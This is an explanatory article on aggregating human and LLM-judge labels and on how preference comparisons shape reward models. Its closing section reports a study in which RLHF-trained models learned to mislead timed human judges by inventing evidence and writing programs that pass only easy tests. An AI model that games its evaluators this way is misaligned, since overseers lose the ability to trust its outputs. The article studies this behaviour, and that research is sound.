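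Some of these errors may be defensible answers, because Kohli counted only the answer that most of the 100 people chose as correct, and many ChaosNLI items have more than one defensible reading. But this can't explain the whole result. The panel was worth only about 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and about 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

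Stronger models also make these mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their ten-judge panel used five small, openly available models, each with two different prompts.

| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges built from small models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
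| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three strong models all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They had the lowest effective number of votes but were the most accurate panel. (The first panel's 60% accuracy counts ties as wrong, and 13% of its votes were ties.) A developer who chose a panel by its effective number of votes alone would choose badly. The number is more useful for deciding how much to trust a panel's agreement or estimating how much another judge would add.

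Counting votes as if they were independent can also lead a developer to claim that one system is better than another when the evidence doesn't support it. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench and tested whether the panel significantly preferred one set of responses. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when they treated the ten votes on each pair as separate observations, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

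The evidence on how to make a panel more diverse is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. But Kohli found that the most closely correlated pairs came from different developers, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most correlated pair. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the number of votes the panel was worth. In Hossain and colleagues' data, strong and small models shared few errors, and adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own reached 93.3%.

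The 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet together they beat every individual judge. Kohli found the opposite, but the *SynthAVE* result means that a low effective number of votes doesn't show that a panel is useless. A team can check whether its panel helps by comparing it with the best single judge on items whose answers the team trusts.

Another option is to examine the judges' reasons as well as their votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model find the step at which several solutions to a problem diverged and judge which continuation was sound. Across four ways of organising the solvers, this was about 3 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The method can select a correct minority answer, but only if at least one solver found it. The experiments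 used small models and questions with known answers, and the researchers trained the judging model on some of those questions, which they could not do for disputes about hateful posts because those have no known answers.

### Why more judges may not help

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a rule that assumes independence can keep making mistakes however many judges a team adds. This can happen even when every judge is better than chance and the rule uses each judge's true error rates.

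A simplified version of their construction shows how. Suppose half of all replies are harmful. When a reply is harmless, about 60% of the judges call it harmless. On harmful replies, the judges' errors are correlated. About 90% of the judges correctly label four-fifths of these replies as harmful. The other fifth contain something that misleads the judges, and about 90% of them call these replies harmless. Each judge therefore correctly labels about 74% of the harmful replies and 60% of the harmless ones.

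Suppose 90% of 1,000 judges call a reply harmless. This means the reply is harmful and has misled most of them, because harmless replies split the judges about 60 to 40. A rule that assumes independence would instead treat the vote as overwhelming evidence that the reply is harmless. It will be wrong about one harmful reply in five, or 10% of all replies, and adding judges won't change this. A rule based on the actual voting pattern would label a reply harmful whenever the vote was lopsided, whichever side won, and its error rate would approach zero.

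The proof shows that such cases are possible, not that they are common, and a team has to estimate the pattern from data before using it. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether this works in practice with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. They estimated every rule's settings without using the right answers. Their two new rules allow for judges that tend to vote together. In one, this tendency is the same whatever the true answer is, and in the other it can differ, as in the example.

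| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same dependence for both answers | Different dependence for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The gain of 7 or 8 percentage points over the weighted vote is large for a change that requires no new labels. On the toxicity task, though, the correct answer was defined as the one at least half of the human annotators gave, so the 79% measures agreement with a human majority. The results table also omits the best single judge, which often did better than the panel in Kohli's study.

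Kohli is more pessimistic about clever rules. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than majority vote on the main items, and neither it nor weighting the judges by their accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A rule that took correlations into account closed about 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than majority vote on another. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different data and didn't test the same rules. A better rule can help only when judges' mistakes leave a recognisable pattern in the votes, and there is no such pattern when they all give the same wrong answer in the way they would give a right one.

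### Looking beyond the majority

Sometimes a minority knows something that most people don't. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method for finding the right answer in such cases. Everyone answers the question and predicts how many others will say yes. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

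Suppose 65% say yes, but the average prediction is that 80% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes, more than the 20% people expected, so it is the "surprisingly popular" answer. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital expect most others to get it wrong, while those who say yes have no reason to expect much disagreement.

The mathematical argument involves two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say it is. In the other, it isn't, but 65% still say it is. If people understand this but aren't certain which world they live in, their average prediction of the yes vote will fall between 65% and 90%. The actual yes vote will therefore be below the prediction if the answer is no and above it if the answer is yes. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) sets out the rule and the theorem behind it for two possible answers. With a large enough crowd, the rule finds the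 truth even when most people are wrong.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote. It fails when people misjudge how common a mistaken belief is. Suppose 90% of people say that astronauts have landed on the moon and 10% deny it. If the majority expect 95% agreement and the deniers expect 80%, the average prediction is 93.5% agreement. Denial is more common (10%) than people predicted (6.5%), so the rule selects denial as the correct answer. The rule also needs many people and an extra question for each item, so it doesn't suit a project with three annotators per reply.

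In 2004 Prelec had used the same comparison for another purpose, to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. He called the method the Bayesian truth serum. Part of each person's score is

log (share who gave this answer ÷ average predicted share)

and the rest rewards accurate predictions of the shares. (Prelec takes a geometric average of the predictions.) With average predictions of 80% and 20%, someone who answered no to the Philadelphia question would score 0.56 for it, and someone who answered yes would score −0.21. Prelec proved that, in a large group of people who start from the same background beliefs, no one can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

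A 2012 survey by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec covered more than 2,000 psychologists. Those whose answers earned charity donations under this scheme admitted to more questionable research practices than a comparison group did. This would be expected if the scheme made people more honest, although nobody knew how many had really done these things. But honest annotators can still be wrong. The scheme could help a team find out which replies people really prefer, but it can't supply medical knowledge that the annotators lack. The proof also doesn't rule out other arrangements, such as everyone agreeing to give the same answer.

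Another approach looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. On X, formerly Twitter, users can write Community Notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe how the platform replaced majority rule in March 2022 with a "bridging" rule that requires support from people with different points of view. The rule predicts each rating roughly as

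rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program estimates raters' viewpoints from their ratings alone, placing people who rate the same notes alike close together. Whether it shows a note then depends on the note's helpfulness term, which excludes support that a shared viewpoint can explain.

Suppose 90 raters from one political camp and 10 from the other rate two notes. The first camp unanimously likes a partisan note, which only 20% of the second camp finds helpful. In both camps, 75% like the other note. By simple count the partisan note wins, 92% to 75%. If the two camps count equally, it gets 60% and loses. (The real rule is more complicated, but it has a similar effect.)

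Bertani and colleagues conclude that the change reduced polarisation, which is different from making the notes more accurate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the rule's accuracy using simulated raters and notes whose true helpfulness the researchers had set. When all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the rule was highly accurate and wrongly held back few helpful notes. The simulations also suggest that the rule could become much less reliable when the notes are polarised but the raters aren't, because there are then no opposing camps to compare.

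The rule can also fail to reach a decision. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that it can't approve a note until people on both sides have rated it, and a small language community may never have enough raters. A true correction will also stay hidden if one camp refuses to accept it. And if both camps believe the same medical myth, a note that repeats it can pass. Agreement across a political divide is good evidence that partisanship didn't produce the answer, but it doesn't rule out mistakes unrelated to politics.

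### One diagnosis from three dermatologists

Researchers often test models against combined labels, so the rule for combining them can change how accurate a model seems. Google's researchers faced this problem when they built a system to identify skin conditions from photographs, described in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019). Doctors rarely take biopsies of rashes, so the researchers had to test the system against dermatologists' opinions. Three dermatologists reviewed each test case and listed up to three possible diagnoses each, and a voting procedure combined their lists. The combined diagnoses were more reproducible than individual ones, with a score of 0.73 against 0.62, but a more reproducible diagnosis can still be wrong.

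*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) examines what happens when researchers reduce such lists to a single correct answer. Suppose the dermatologists' lists suggest a 60% chance of eczema and a 40% chance of psoriasis. The usual test treats eczema as the right answer, so a model that answers "eczema" gets full marks despite a 40% chance of being wrong, and one that answers "psoriasis" gets none. If a model tends to choose the diagnosis that the dermatologists narrowly favored, its measured accuracy will be too high.

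Stutz and colleagues generated many plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions in each case, based on what the dermatologists had written, instead of choosing a single answer. They scored the models against each set and averaged the results. The spread of the scores shows how uncertain the measured accuracy is. They found serious uncertainty in much of the dataset. The usual method overestimated the models' performance, and allowing for the uncertainty could change the results by several percentage points. The probabilities still come from the same dermatologists, so if all of them mistake one condition for another, this method won't reveal it.

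A later Google study, *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024), shows how much may depend on contested cases. In one of the two clinical datasets it reports on, all three dermatologists on the panel disagreed about 41% of the cases. The table gives the share of cases in which the recorded diagnosis was among the top three guesses.

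| Agreement on the panel | AI system | Comparison dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two agreed | 75% | 75% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% |

The dermatologists were clearly better than the AI system on the cases where the panel agreed, and about equal to it on the rest. The disputed cases may be hard for everybody, and their recorded diagnoses may often be wrong, so that a correct guess counts as a mistake. Both would lower the scores, and the table can't show how much each contributed. An overall average would hide the dermatologists' advantage on the cases where the standard is most trustworthy.

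Adding an AI system to the panel may not help with the hardest cases. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined close-up images of skin that both neural networks and expert dermatologists consistently misclassified. Cohen's kappa for the dermatologists' labels was 0.61 on ordinary images but 0.08 on these. People and machines that learned in different ways can still make mistakes on the same images, for instance because the photograph lacks the information needed to classify it.

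### What a combined label can establish

A combined label represents what the annotators' labels have in common, after the rule for combining them has allowed for the kinds of error it can handle. It is the truth only if the rule's assumptions hold. Majority vote requires independent errors and annotators who are usually right about each kind of item. Dawid and Skene's method can correct for differences in skill, and a model of dependence between annotators can correct for some shared mistakes, but both need assumptions about how the mistakes arise.

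The labels alone can't confirm all of these assumptions. In the example of the 20 posts that mention weapons, three annotators called them threatening and two called them harmless. The labels would have been the same if the posts had been real threats and the two dissenters had missed them. Any rule that uses only these labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. To distinguish the two cases, the team needs other information, such as a check of some of the posts by someone who can tell a museum page from a threat.

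## What preference comparisons teach a reward model

Training a reward model also combines labels. Even if only one person compared each pair of replies, the model must give every reply a single score, so it merges the choices of everyone who contributed.

### From choices to scores

An annotator reads a prompt and two replies, A and B, and picks the one she prefers. Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each reply has a score *s* and that

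P(A is preferred to B) = e^*s*(A) ÷ (e^*s*(A) + e^*s*(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

As with other labels, training makes the recorded choices more probable. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If A leads by one point and the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores hardly change. If she picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. If 60 of 100 annotators pick A, the total loss is lowest when A leads by log(60 ÷ 40), or 0.41.

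The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change it. Comparisons therefore can't show whether two replies are both good or both bad. If annotators split evenly between two replies, the replies get equal scores, whether both are excellent or both are dangerous.

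The recorded choice also leaves out the annotator's reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated which words annotators looked at while they compared replies. In one example, a user asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One reply suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other talked about condiments and said that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator's attention settled on the remark about weapons, and the annotator chose the reply that contained it. The label alone doesn't show whether the annotator chose that reply because of the remark or in spite of it.

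### When a small preference outvotes a large one

A choice doesn't show how much better the annotator thought one reply was. Suppose 100 annotators value two replies as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to 60 annotators | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value to the other 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Share of choices | 60% | 40% |

The reward model scores A higher, although B is nearly as good for the 60 and far better for the 40.

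A better formula can't solve this problem. Suppose the 60 valued A at 1 and B at 0, while the 40 valued A at 0.9 and B at 1. A would again win 60% of the choices, but it would now have the higher average value, 0.96 against 0.40. Any method that uses only the choices must rank the replies the same way in both cases, so it gets one case wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the order of average values.

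Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. These users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for them but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could pay for college.

If annotators rated each reply on a numerical scale, a model fitted to the ratings could learn each reply's average rating. This works only if one person's 0.9 means about the same as another's. Averaging also gives more influence to people with extreme opinions, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

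### Differences between annotators that nobody records

In the college example, income affects the choices but is not in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, which can also be the annotator's identity, the question she was answering or a passing mood. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

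This has an odd consequence. Add a third reply, C, which all 100 annotators value at 0.5.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The fitted scores predict that B will beat A in 58% of comparisons, but it wins only 40%. Adding C happens to restore the order of the average values here, but if the 60 had ranked C between A and B, A would have stayed ahead. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developer included.

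Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60 falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A's average would still be 60%, but B's would fall to 40% and A would come first. They would need to know a lot about the other annotators to plan this, but an organised group that wanted to influence a public chatbot might manage it.

The proof assumes that the developer compares every pair of replies equally often, collects unlimited choices and uses a model that can give each reply any score. Real projects only approximate this. The problem disappears when people's tastes vary independently and in the same way around each reply's average value, because the scores then rank the replies by those averages (under mild conditions on how tastes vary). Tastes don't vary in the same way for A and B, since everyone likes B but people disagree sharply about A.

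Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in Anthropic's public preference data. Annotators had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

| Labels used in training | Jailbreaks where the harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with annotators about which reply was more helpful |
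|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer often looks more helpful than a refusal, so the helpfulness labels raised the combined model's score for it. The model in the last row predicts a range of scores for each reply, and the researchers judged replies by the low end of that range, so a reply scored badly if one half of the labels favoured it and the other half opposed it. In this case, the developer could have recorded which question each annotator answered and trained a separate model for each question. The cautious score is more useful when annotators have understood the same question differently and nobody knows which interpretation each of them used. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot on them.

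### Length, confidence and formatting

Annotators reward more than the quality they are supposed to judge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive and complex replies were. Annotators preferred more assertive replies, and assertiveness also affected whether they judged a reply to contain errors. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistencies.

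Length still affects ratings in recent data, though by varying amounts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from chatbots with the replies they rated highly. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, but the survey of priorities had not included it. When participants commented in their own words, 32% praised detail and 12% praised brevity. People who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations also rewarded length less. So part of the effect is probably a real preference for fuller answers, which a developer might want the reward model to learn.

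By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. An average can hide larger effects if people prefer long replies to some prompts and short replies to others. But the small difference means a model that always picked the longer reply would probably not predict those choices well.

Datasets also differ in what they can teach a reward model. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared PRISM with MultiPref, which combines expert and non-expert votes, and with votes from arena websites, where visitors compare chatbots' replies. MultiPref and PRISM annotators tended to prefer politer replies, but arena voters didn't. Arena votes also did little to encourage less harmful replies. Structured formatting was relevant to a much larger share of arena comparisons than of PRISM comparisons (0.71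 against 0.20 on the paper's scale). If PRISM's replies seldom differ in formatting, a reward model can learn little about formatting from them.

Annotators also disagree about the same replies. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender on five-point scales. People who rated the same reply gave different answers in 85.3% of cases, although this counts a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group. It was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, so separating the sexes would leave most of the disagreement. According to earlier research cited in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, comparisons tend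 to vary less between annotators than ratings do, but they are still highly subjective.

### Answers with no preference behind them

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators already have preferences when they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the greeting that one person rated 10, 50 and 100, argue that annotators often don't. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types. In each example from PRISM below, one annotator rated the same reply twice.

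| Type of response | What is behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing; the annotator answers because the task requires it | An accurate answer about burying a geocache: 89 and 15 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
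| Measurement artifact | Confusion or a fault in the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Four tests have been proposed for checking whether an annotator's answers reflect a real preference. A team can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the replies, or check whether the annotator's answers to related items are consistent. Someone with a real preference should mostly pass. An annotator who has consistently misunderstood "helpful" will pass too, so the team also has to ask annotators what they think the word means.

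In PRISM, which has ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about greetings, so it isn't surprising that they classed every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude. PRISM's participants also rated replies as part of whole conversations. One participant rated the same "You're welcome" 100 in one conversation and 50 in another, perhaps because one conversation had gone better.

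The rewording test used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no chatbot replies or comparisons, but developers need similar judgements to teach a model what to refuse. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in the dataset that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

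One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Both requests are dangerous, but the first sounds more like sabotage, and on average people rated it 15 points higher. The pair about security research is better evidence because its two versions had nearly the same average rating, 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

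### What happens when a team removes inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures seem to overstate the filter's effect.

To get the first percentage, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt's harm rating was above 50. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and another 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published percentage includes all 28 changes, but a team that removes inconsistent annotators would see only the 17, or 11%. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so removing half of the annotators at random would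 probably have changed some verdicts too.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are the same size, dropping one moves the overall average by about half that amount.

The measure of inconsistency has a more serious problem because it can count careful ratings as inconsistent. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and counted annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot within a theme compared with their ratings overall. But a theme can include both mild and serious requests, so someone who is paying attention might give 10 to a question about privacy settings and 90 to a request for help with stalking. That difference counts as inconsistency under this measure, but it doesn't show that they would change their answers if asked again.

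There is also a good argument for keeping inconsistent answers. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four can fairly be described as weakly preferring A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on that preference can be reasonable. The Bradley-Terry model represents it well by scoring A 1.1 points above B. Suppose a team instead asks each question twice and keeps only matching answers. This person would choose A both times in 56% of cases and B both times in 6%, so A would have 90% of the remaining answers. A's lead would double to 2.2 points, and the reward model would treat a weak preference as a strong one.

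When people have no preference between two replies, random answers do less damage than habitual ones, such as picking the first reply or the longer one. Random answers shrink the gaps between scores without favouring either side. Shuffling the order of the replies deals with the habit of picking the first one, and is easier than removing people. The habit of picking the longer reply is harder to deal with because some people do want longer replies.

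Filtering annotators can remove a point of view as well as noise. In PluriHarms, the annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues counted as inconsistent tended to rate prompts as less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). Removing them would therefore make a safety model stricter, with no evidence in the data that the stricter judgements are more correct. It is less clear whether any social group would be underrepresented as a result. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated people gave lower harm ratings, and that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones, but annotators' traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency, though their analysis of PluriHarms had only 97 annotators, too few to rule out small effects. A team that uses a filter should compare the backgrounds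 and answers of the people it removes with those of the people it keeps.

### Changing the scale or the treatment of disagreement

Even consistent annotators may like more than one reply, and a forced choice hides this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians mark each of three replies as acceptable or not. The paper opens with the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

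Three people judged the replies to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, more than one reply was accepted by at least two of the three people. The researchers see this as agreement that choosing a single winner would hide. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had made each decision independently at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%. The result mainly shows that people were willing to accept several replies, as they did in 70% of their individual judgements, and isn't evidence that particular groups agreed on particular answers.

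A reward model trained on enough forced choices would give two equally popular replies similar scores. But the scores wouldn't show that both replies were acceptable, because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Developers who need that information have to ask labellers for it separately. Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so their study can't show how much this would change a chatbot's behaviour.

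Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on their toxicity ratings, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' outputs, and it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The table shows how far toxicity fell after fine-tuning.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
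|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Used the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority vote, which Ali and colleagues take as a sign that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the difference could come from the amount of data. Unanimous ratings were rare, so using only those discarded most of the replies, while keeping every rating gave the models about three ratings per reply. But averaging, like majority vote, leaves only one rating per reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. An average reflects a strong minority opinion, which a majority vote ignores.

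The number of points on the scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Participants always answered on five points, and the researchers merged the answers afterwards, dropping neutral ones for the two-point version. The experiment therefore shows how much is lost by discarding detail after people answer, but people given only two options might answer differently.

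The choice of annotators also affected the models. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. That difference is less than half the gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority's. A team could therefore recruit a balanced group of annotators and still change the model more by how it combines their ratings. However, a lower toxicity score shows only that training pushed the models further in one direction, not that they better represent the participants' differing opinions.

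### What a preference label is evidence of

A preference label is direct evidence that a particular person chose one reply over another under a particular protocol. It is evidence that the chosen reply is more accurate only if annotators could detect the inaccuracies and cared about them. Long texts are hard to compare, so annotators overlook things. *DxHF* (2025) addresses this problem with an interface that breaks replies into separate claims and highlights related ones, which should make errors easier to see.

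Suppose annotators compare a correct reply with a wrong one that sounds more confident. Those who spot the error always choose the correct reply, and those who miss it choose the confident one 65% of the time. If 40% of annotators spot the error, the correct reply wins 61% of the comparisons. If only 10% do, it wins about 42%, and the reward model learns to score the wrong reply higher. Adding more annotators who spot the error at the same rate would only make that result more certain.

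The break-even point in this example is about 23%. Even within the same dataset, annotators may well notice simple arithmetic mistakes more often than that and wrong drug doses less often. Developers citing preference labels as evidence of accuracy therefore need to know how often their annotators notice each kind of error. The errors that annotators miss matter even more when chatbots are trained to score well on the reward model.

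## When models are trained to win the judge's approval

A likelihood ratio measured on one set of outputs may not hold for another. Training a model on an annotator's approval fills the outputs she sees with more of what she approves, including both correct answers and wrong ones that she can't tell from correct ones. Her approval can therefore become weaker evidence even though her judgment hasn't gotten worse.

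### The same annotator, weaker evidence

Suppose an annotator approves every correct answer and every wrong answer whose error she can't see, and rejects the rest. The table shows 1,000 answers from a model before training, and two ways training on her approval might change them.

| | Correct | Visible error | Hidden error | Approved | Likelihood ratio of approval | Chance that an approved answer is correct |
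|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 450 | 50 | 55% | 10 | 91% |
| Training mostly corrects errors | 900 | 10 | 90 | 99% | 1.1 | 91% |
| Training mostly hides errors | 500 | 100 | 400 | 90% | 1.25 | 56% |

Either way the likelihood ratio falls almost to 1, because most of the remaining errors are ones she can't see. This does little harm if training mostly corrects errors, because the model is far more accurate and its approved answers are as reliable as before. If training mostly hides errors, the approval rate climbs from 55% to 90% while accuracy stays at 50%. A developer who still relied on the ratio measured before training would put the chance that an approved answer is correct at 91%, when it is 56%.

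Whether training makes a model more accurate or makes its errors harder to spot depends partly on what the model can learn. Answering correctly is a dependable way to win approval if the model can learn to do it. If the questions are too hard for it, or it lacks the information to answer them, it can raise its score only by making errors that the annotator misses.

### An experiment with timed judges

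In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval can hide errors in this way, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. In APPS, a programming benchmark, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for the problem, 34 on average. The models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, were small even for 2024.

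The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of question, and the other from votes on the website Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with the judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

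People then judged 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after training. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

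| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three setups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how convincing its errors were each time. The judges spent at least as much time checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540).

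An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If the model was right about half the time, this means judges approved its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Combining the two sets of figures gives approval a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3 before training and 0.7 after, so approval had become weak evidence that an answer was wrong. With 250 questions, some of the drop below 1 could be due to chance.

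The judges' comments suggest why they missed the errors. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which a judge cited as the reason for agreeing. One program from the trained coding model passed all four of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. That model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, so judges had to rely on testing them instead of reading them.

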